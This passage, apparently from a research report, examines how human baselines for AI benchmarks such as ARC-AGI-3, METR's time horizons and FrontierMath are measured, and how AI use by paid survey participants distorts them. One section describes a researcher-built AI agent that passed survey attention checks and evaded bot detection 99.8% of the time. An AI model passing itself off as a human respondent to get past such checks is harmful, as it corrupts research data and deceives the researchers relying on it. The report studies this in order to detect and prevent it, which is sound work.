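Many of these problems would be easier to spot if researchers published each person's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend. Readers could then calculate both the average and the vote, or drop a question with a faulty answer key. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, compares people and models on 60 items. Its developers lost the item-by-item human results before release, so nobody can check the human total, which is all that remains.

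Published baselines can also lack basic facts about their participants. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, measuring task length by human completion time. Its researchers recruited people through their professional networks and recorded 733 attempts, but they can't say how many people took part because their two sets of records have no common participant identifier. The completion times come only from successful attempts, so who was in those networks could affect the result considerably.

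*RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, avoids SuperGLUE's mismatch between samples. It drew 640 items from about 6,000 and had 24 people answer 100 each, so every item got between two and five human answers. It then scored the models on the same 640 items and combined the scores in the same way. This adds little work, since running a model on a subset is easy.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of good practice for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Besides who took part, it covers the margin of error on the human score, the time people were allowed and typically spent, and how the researchers motivated them. Motivation matters because careless experts would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers must give these details in their own report even when somebody else collected the baseline, which would let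 readers see how a borrowed score was produced.

If there is no human baseline, perhaps because the law restricts who may see the questions, the standard asks developers to explain why and offer another comparison, such as a danger threshold set by experts. It also allows the developer of a weaker model to show that the model scores below a leading one, but warns that comparing models only with each other can hide a gradual rise in scores to a worrying level.

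Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Counting criteria met only partly, the best-documented individual test met at most five of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report, compared with 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 11 of 23 in the Claude report.

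All three companies published their reports before the standard existed, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write the standard. They admit that applying it takes judgement, and they invited the companies to dispute their findings. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The three reports date from spring 2025, so they can't show how companies report their tests now.

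The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human baseline, readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a dangerous level. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was small enough to be chance.

One of those added baselines has the same flaw as many of the older ones. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this, and they report that o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, although the questions also differed slightly. If the experts' scores would change by a similar amount, their baseline is about 15 points too low for a fair comparison with Gemini.

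## New human studies behind current benchmarks

Some benchmark developers now collect their own human data instead of taking a score from elsewhere. In three recent efforts, members of the public played unfamiliar games, professionals worked on timed software tasks, and mathematicians competed against an AI model. These studies avoided many of the faults in older baselines, but each produced several defensible human figures, and how AI compared with people sometimes depended on which figure was presented as the main result.

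### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, recruited 458 members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants earned about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved.

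This study matched conditions for people and AI models more closely than most human baselines do. Everybody got one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. People and models received the same opening prompt and list of possible actions, and neither group was told that this was an ARC test.

The headline result is that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each game, usually out of ten or so who tried. Participants attempted about nine games per session, so the 100% describes the group and not any one person. ARC Prize also excluded or revised games that proved too hard. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten players will solve it is

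$$1-0.9^{10}-10\times 0.1\times 0.9^{9}\approx 26\%,$$

so a game that defeats most people could still qualify as solvable.

In the published results for 25 of the games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a full solution. The share rises to 45% without one game that accounts for 54 of the plays. In one game, all ten people who played it finished, but in another only two of 14 did. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the plays ended in a full solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the games as ones "that humans solve with ease", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

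The 42% figure understates how well players did because it leaves out partial success. In one ten-level game, four of 11 players finished and another four completed every level but the last. Players also had only about ten minutes per game on average, so some might have finished with more time.

A similar 100% figure caused a dispute over the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. Its leaderboard listed a human panel at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which made the newer test look slightly easier for people. But the 98% was the score of one person who attempted every task, while the 100% meant that at least two people solved each task, at least in part. On the tasks that determine AI systems' scores, nine or ten people tried each task, and on average about 4.8 of them solved it. Critics argued that the leaderboard should therefore have listed people at about 53%. An AI system that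 scored 60% would be far behind the panel but ahead of the average participant.

### Turning actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a model learns. For each level that the model completes, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2.$$

Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most $(1+2+3+4)/15$, or 66.7%.

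Because the formula squares the ratio, the choice of human figure strongly affects the score. The Decoder reported that at launch the figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, partly because the old figure was too sensitive to luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest route.

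Suppose that the second-best person finishes a level in 12 actions, the median person in 20 and an AI model in 40.

| Player | Actions | Score with the second-best person as baseline | Score with the median person as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 40 | 9% | 25% |
| Median person | 20 | 36% | 100% |
| Second-best person | 12 | 100% | 115% (the maximum) |

The model's score nearly triples although it played no better. Under the old baseline, the median person would have scored only 36%, so matching "human performance" meant playing much better than the typical player.

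The April update also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, but that would roughly triple GPT-5.4's launch score of 0.26%, as in the invented example. Models at that time were far behind people with either baseline.

The higher maximum lets a model make up for a slow level with fast ones. A score of 100% therefore no longer guarantees that a model matched or beat the median on every level, although ARC Prize still describes it that way.

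The median covers only the players who completed the level. If an even number did, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle action counts. In one public game, two of 12 players finished, so the baseline for the last level would be the higher of their two counts. The typical player of that game did not complete the last level and so has no action count to compare with a model's.

### A model that beats the median player

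OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached this baseline in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Leaving out the players who got stuck probably makes the baseline stricter, since they would presumably have needed more actions than those who finished, so the omission doesn't weaken this result. Completion rates would also favour Astra, because its best score requires finishing nearly every level, while people finished the public games 42% of the time.

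That best score depends on the software around the model. On games separate from the 25 public ones, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The comparison with the median player comes from the second set-up.

The standard software is better for ranking models because it treats every company's models alike. The other set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, because someone who has just worked out a rule normally remembers their reasoning when making the next move. People did have one disadvantage, since they had no scratch pad while Astra could keep written notes.

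Both set-ups leave the model to work out each game. Software tailored to a game can change the result greatly. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had hand-crafted help and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In a further test, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built tools such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats that test's result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

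### Measuring tasks in human hours

In ARC-AGI-3, people supply the score that a model has to beat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead uses people's working time to measure how hard a task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The paper's 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to software projects that take many hours.

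For each model, they fitted a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one-half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

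A 50-minute horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the horizon is based on human times, it can be no more reliable than those times are.

Those times came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left the other 272 out of the time estimates.

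When several people completed the same task, the researchers combined their times with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with 2.5 hours for an ordinary average. METR estimates that an ordinary average would have made the times about 25% longer overall.

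METR left failed attempts out of its estimates of task length because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but it concedes that including them would raise the estimates. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third is still stuck after six, the task counts as two hours long, although the third attempt suggests it can take more than six.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by somebody who contributed one of the tasks, points out that attempts mostly stopped at eight hours and gives a more extreme example. A task that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to 100 hours will appear to be about the same length if enough people finish both within eight hours to provide a time.

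The choice of people matters much more than either of these conventions. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, so a fix that takes a contractor three hours would take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues measured the fixes in contractors' time, the AI agents' results were consistent with their horizons.

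METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An employer who takes a two-hour horizon to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work could overestimate the model's ability several times over.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample". He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

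METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon, and that the trend tolerates large errors. In a 2025 blog post about the paper, METR notes that if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given horizon would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, and at seven months each they take

$$\log_2 10\times 7\approx 23\text{ months}.$$

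This is a good answer to errors that affect all tasks alike, but not to Witkin's complaint about realism. An error that grows with task length would also change the trend. The human data is weakest for the longest tasks. When METR released a larger test in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times.

The *Notes* describe an estimate based mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the task's contributor had recruited, because nobody METR hired completed the task. Both the contributor and the playtester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both, but the result was still odd because METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

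The contributor was surprised to find that removing every estimated task from the analysis hardly changed the forecast. This may be because AI models never succeeded at most of these tasks, so it made little difference whether METR counted them as 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later models, and METR similarly worries that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

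A more recent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allows for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

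One possible bias remains untested, because ErnestScribbler didn't have the data. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they would have if the same people had done all the tasks. In that case, horizons have been growing faster than the published trend.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the larger test, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

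Even if human times were measured perfectly, the same proportional increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

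The evidence for rapid growth on tasks of this kind is strong because the result holds under several ways of handling the human data. A particular model's horizon is far less certain, so ranking two models on a 20% difference would be unwise.

### Tasks too long to time

By early 2026 even the larger test was nearly too easy for the best models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

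Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. One of the original paper's authors wrote in reply to the *Notes* that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human attempts for the paper. Those attempts totalled 2,529 hours, which would cover only about 15 attempts at a month-long task (167 working hours), before allowing for failures.

METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original test. Some AI abilities are still improving exponentially. If nobody has timed a person on a task, its length in human hours is an assumption about human behaviour, even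 if experts estimated it.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For tasks like these, the time a person would need may be a poor predictor of how hard the task is for a model.

### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics questions ranging from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that challenge Fields Medalists. In 2025 its developer, Epoch AI, held a contest at MIT for about forty specialists and exceptional undergraduates. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight teams of four or five spent 4.5 hours on 23 questions. They could use the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders for help.

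On average, the teams solved 19% of the 23 questions, or between four and five. One of the two best AI models on the contest questions at the time, o4-mini-medium, solved 22%, or five. Counting every question that at least one of the eight teams got right, the teams together solved 35%, or eight. The model's lead over the average team is less than one question, which is far too small in a sample of 23 to show whether the model or the average team is better.

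The average probably underestimates a fully qualified team, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The combined score gives people eight attempts at each question and the model only one, so the comparison would be fairer if the model also had eight. Epoch AI concluded that the best estimate of human performance on these questions lies between the average and the combined score, at around 20% to 30%.

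The contest also had more research-level questions than the full benchmark (70% compared with 40%), so Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty.

| Way of counting | People | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, contest questions | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team, contest questions | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, reweighted | about 30% | about 37% |
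| Solved by at least one team, reweighted | 52% | about 37% |

Reweighting the scores does not change the rankings. However, the model scored only 19% on the full benchmark, and people's reweighted scores are higher than that by either measure.

That comparison is unreliable, because the same reweighting predicts 37% for the model, nearly twice its actual score. Epoch AI suspects the easier questions in the contest were easier than usual for their level. If so, the reweighted human scores are probably too high as well. Scaling them down in the same proportion would give roughly 15% to 27%, although people and models may not benefit equally from easy questions.

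Other features of the contest could have raised or lowered the human score. The organisers chose questions to suit the participants' knowledge, because they wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of learning. This helped the participants, since no mathematician knows every field in the benchmark. But advanced questions earned two points and general ones earned one, with a bonus point for each subject in which a team solved at least one question. A team playing to win might therefore have skipped easier questions that would have raised its percentage.

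The mathematicians were also limited to one long afternoon. Those who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per question. Epoch AI thinks people might have done much better with more time, so the result doesn't show what they could do in a week.

The organisers expected AI to pass even the higher human estimates by the end of 2025. The outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, a harder set of FrontierMath questions launched after the contest. Whether a 2025 model was ahead of people depended on which human estimate was used (19%, 35% or 52%), but a model that solves nearly everything is ahead under all three.

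## AI use by paid study participants

Many human baselines come from people who work unsupervised at home, are paid for finishing, and can open a chatbot in another tab. If they do, part of the "human" score comes from a model, possibly the one under test. This was less of a risk with the mathematicians who competed at MIT in 2025, who couldn't use generative AI, and with ARC Prize's players, who came to a test centre.

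### An early warning from Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for AI use among paid participants about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical paper abstracts to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

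Existing AI detectors did badly on such summaries. One identified only six of ten that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own detector on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 written by ChatGPT. In tests it was right at least 97% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be.

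They also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. This is weak evidence that the detector rarely flags human writing, because one that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would clear all five about one time in 20. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Thirteen of them shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers had probably pasted text from somewhere else, and the detector flagged ten of these.

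The range of 33% to 46% accounts only for differences in how strict the detector was. Allowing for the small sample widens it to between 20% and 61%. Both ranges apply to a single task that suits chatbots unusually well. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific a month later and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

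### More recent estimates

Estimates for Prolific from 2025 and 2026 are much lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted answers that they apparently hadn't typed themselves, even though the researchers had tried to deter this.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because of copying and pasting. Each group had about 50 people, so 8% is four people. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, but when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

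The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers could see what participants had asked ChatGPT. They obtained the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of participants had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

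1% is probably too low an estimate of AI use in a benchmark's human baseline. AI use was more common in studies that took longer or paid more, and baseline studies often do both. Sehgal and colleagues also couldn't see people's conversations with other chatbots, which three-quarters of the group used more than once a month. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who presumably use AI more than the average Prolific participant.

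In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Many treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey typically took longer than everyone else, about ten minutes instead of six, though this difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI for parts of their own survey responses.

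### AI agents that complete surveys alone

An AI agent can also complete a survey on its own. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent Westwood built that passed standard attention checks, which are simple questions researchers include to catch bots and careless participants. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

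His experiment shows that such an agent is possible, but not how many there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying undetected on a recruitment platform, where an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid checks across many surveys. The objection is sound, although one co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

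Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, and his colleagues tried to measure how common AI agents are among online study participants in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk as automated, compared with no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like those of scripted bots than of AI agents.

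Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in tests the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. If the tool missed an agent, the study would count that agent as a person.

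Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now, though he expects agents to improve. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, has detected genuine AI agents but puts their share at less than 0.1%. Both companies have an interest in reassuring their customers.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) is much less reassuring. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed tests designed to catch AI ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If 2.4% of real people fail and every agent does, about 4% of respondents were agents on the platform with the lowest failure rate, and about 40% on the one with the highest.

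People may be less careful at home than in front of a researcher, so distracted humans could account for some of the failures and part of the gap between these results and Gordon's. But it would take a lot of distraction to explain 41%. The rate remains uncertain, and signs of automation can mislead even the researchers who propose them. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* reports that odd response times in its own Prolific data had raised suspicions of bots, but that the evidence was insufficient.

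### What AI answers do to a human score

Suppose people working alone would get 70% of a test's questions right and a model would get 95%. If the model supplies 30% of the answers and people supply the rest, the "human" score is

$$0.3\times 95\% + 0.7\times 70\% = 77.5\%.$$

Another AI system that scores 75% would then seem to be behind people, although it is five points ahead of them.

If a model with accuracy $m$ supplies a share $c$ of the answers, and people alone have accuracy $h$, the measured score is $h + c(m-h)$. The table gives this score for people who would score 70% on their own.

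| Share of answers from the model | Score if the model is 95% accurate | Score if the model is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| 9% | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| 84% | 91.0% | 44.8% |

When participants submit a model's answers as their own, the measured human score moves towards that model's score, so the gap between them shrinks whichever is higher. If 30% of the answers come from the model, a 25-point gap becomes 17.5 points. This alone can't reverse the ranking of people and that model, but it can change whether people score above or below a different model.

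Most of the published rates can't be used directly in this formula because they are per person or per submission, not per answer. In 40% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the participant had only one exchange with ChatGPT. The share of answers that came from AI could therefore be well below the share of submissions with any AI help.

Participants who use AI don't always score as well as the AI would. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, suspected AI users outscored other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

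That makes it hard to correct a score afterwards. A researcher who saw a score of 77.5% could work back to the human accuracy of 70% if she knew the model's accuracy and its share of the answers. If she thought the share was 20% instead of 30%, she would get 73.1%.

Correcting the average also wouldn't restore the variety of human answers. Veselovsky and colleagues found that suspected AI summaries resembled each other much more than human ones did. This is a problem for anyone testing whether a model's answers vary as human answers do, because some of the answers in the human sample may come from a model. Researchers who openly use simulated respondents know which answers are simulated, but in this case they don't.

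### Studies that allow AI help

Some researchers let participants use AI, and whether that is a fault depends on what they want to compare.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, hired more than 420 people as fact checkers to answer questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. The instructions let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on those alone. The paper still calls this condition "unassisted", presumably because the researchers provided no AI help. The participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

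People without AI might have done worse, so the 19-point gap may understate the model's lead over them. The study also reported a measure of how often people could correct the model: people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Participants who consulted a chatbot could have repeated its mistakes, so people working without one might catch more of them.

*AppSci-Bench* describes its assisted baseline more clearly. Participants could use a coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8, and the benchmark compared them with the same model working alone. Averaged over seven tasks, people with the assistant scored 0.58 out of 1 and the model alone scored 0.54. People scored higher on four tasks and the model on three.

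Comparing people using a model with the same model working alone gives an estimate of what a person adds. On average, people added little, although they drew out 83% of the requirements from a simulated customer, compared with 59% for the model alone. The estimate is very rough because only two people tried each task and the model alone ran in different software. The model-only average is also inflated because it covers only builds that succeeded.

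A company choosing between a developer with a coding assistant and an assistant working alone would want to compare their performance. To measure how much an assistant helps people, researchers also need scores for people working without one. *ChatBench* (2025) collected 7,148 answers from people working alone and 7,336 from people using a chatbot, all to the same set of questions.

People who use AI do not always score higher than people who don't. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at checking whether social science results could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the human-only teams.

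### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this, along with technical obstacles, on 720 people recruited through Prolific. A direct request, combined with showing the text as an image so that people couldn't copy it, cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Just asking for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect. With the direct request, even the summaries that seemed human kept less of the essential information.

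Xu and Malkin also tried directly asking Prolific participants for human answers. The number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents in the researchers' own trials. When the survey included it, Claude's browser agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30.

Blocking copy and paste worked less well. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Blocking also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so the people who get around it are harder to find.

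Keystroke logging keeps that evidence, but researchers have to collect more personal data and check suspicious cases by hand. It is also much less useful for multiple-choice tests, where a participant can read the chatbot's answer and click on it. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI help doesn't cover.

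Participants currently risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions banned AI. Excluding the 21 heaviest users would have cut the overall rate of AI use from 1% to 0.4%, but a platform would need to identify them in advance.

Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that Westwood wants platforms to verify that participants are real. The polling company Verasight recommends panels with verified members. Verification should help against fake accounts, but a verified person can still ask a chatbot for the answers.

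Testing in person deals with both problems if someone watches the participants, but it costs far more. ARC Prize paid its players about $87 an hour and also needed a venue, while Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour online. In-person testing also limits the sample to people who can travel to the venue. Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens as a last resort, which would allow remote supervision with some loss of privacy, but they didn't test it.

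A researcher who can't afford to supervise everyone could give the same questions to a small supervised group and a large online one. If the online group did much better, AI use would be one likely explanation. The two groups would have to be similar, and the supervised group couldn't be too small, because with only 50 people a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

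## Comparisons of simulated respondents with real ones

Some researchers openly collect survey answers from models instead of people, because simulated respondents cost very little and never drop out. Since 2022 they have compared simulated answers with real ones from elections, opinion surveys and more than 200 experiments.

### Ways to make a model answer as a person

The easiest way to simulate a respondent is to describe a person in the prompt. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the survey records of real Americans into short first-person profiles, such as that of a conservative, strongly Republican, white, upper-class young man. They then had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Doing this once for every person in a representative survey gives a "silicon sample" with the same mix of ages, races and parties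 as the human one. Matching that mix helps because the people who write on the internet aren't a cross-section of the public, but it doesn't correct mistakes in how the model portrays each kind of person.

A digital twin simulates one person. Researchers give the model that person's interview transcript or earlier survey answers, then ask how they would answer other questions. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on people's answers from past surveys and experiments.

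### Predicting votes from a short profile

Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3's votes with those of the people behind the profiles in three presidential elections.

| Election | Republican share, people | Republican share, GPT-3 | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

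The 2020 result is the most impressive, since GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the profiles included each person's party and ideology, and almost anyone could guess a vote from those. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but did little better than chance for independents who leaned towards neither party. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists expect these voters to be hard to predict.

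Accurate predictions of individual votes also didn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the overall result. From 2012 to 2020, GPT-3 predicted a growing share of individual votes correctly, but its error in the Republican vote share grew from about one percentage point to six. Its mistakes in favour of each party mostly cancelled out in 2012 but not in 2020. GPT-3 gave the Republicans too few votes in 2016 and too many in 2020, so correcting the 2020 estimate by the 2016 error would have made it worse.

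In another test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe a party's supporters. Evaluators judged GPT-3's lists to be human-written about as often as the real ones (61.2% versus 61.7%), but GPT-3's lists were a poorer guide to the party of the person they were supposed to come from. Evaluators guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 60.1% of the human ones.

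### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 such experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). They predicted each effect by comparing answers between the simulated groups. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

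GPT-4's training data might have included the results. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, the published version of the study, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and tests for this possibility. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the training data ended. This is probably the best evidence for simulation so far.

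A high correlation only means that larger real effects tend to come with larger predictions. The correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were three times too large, and GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. The correlation was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (experiments that compare many interventions at once), though pooled expert forecasts did about equally well there.

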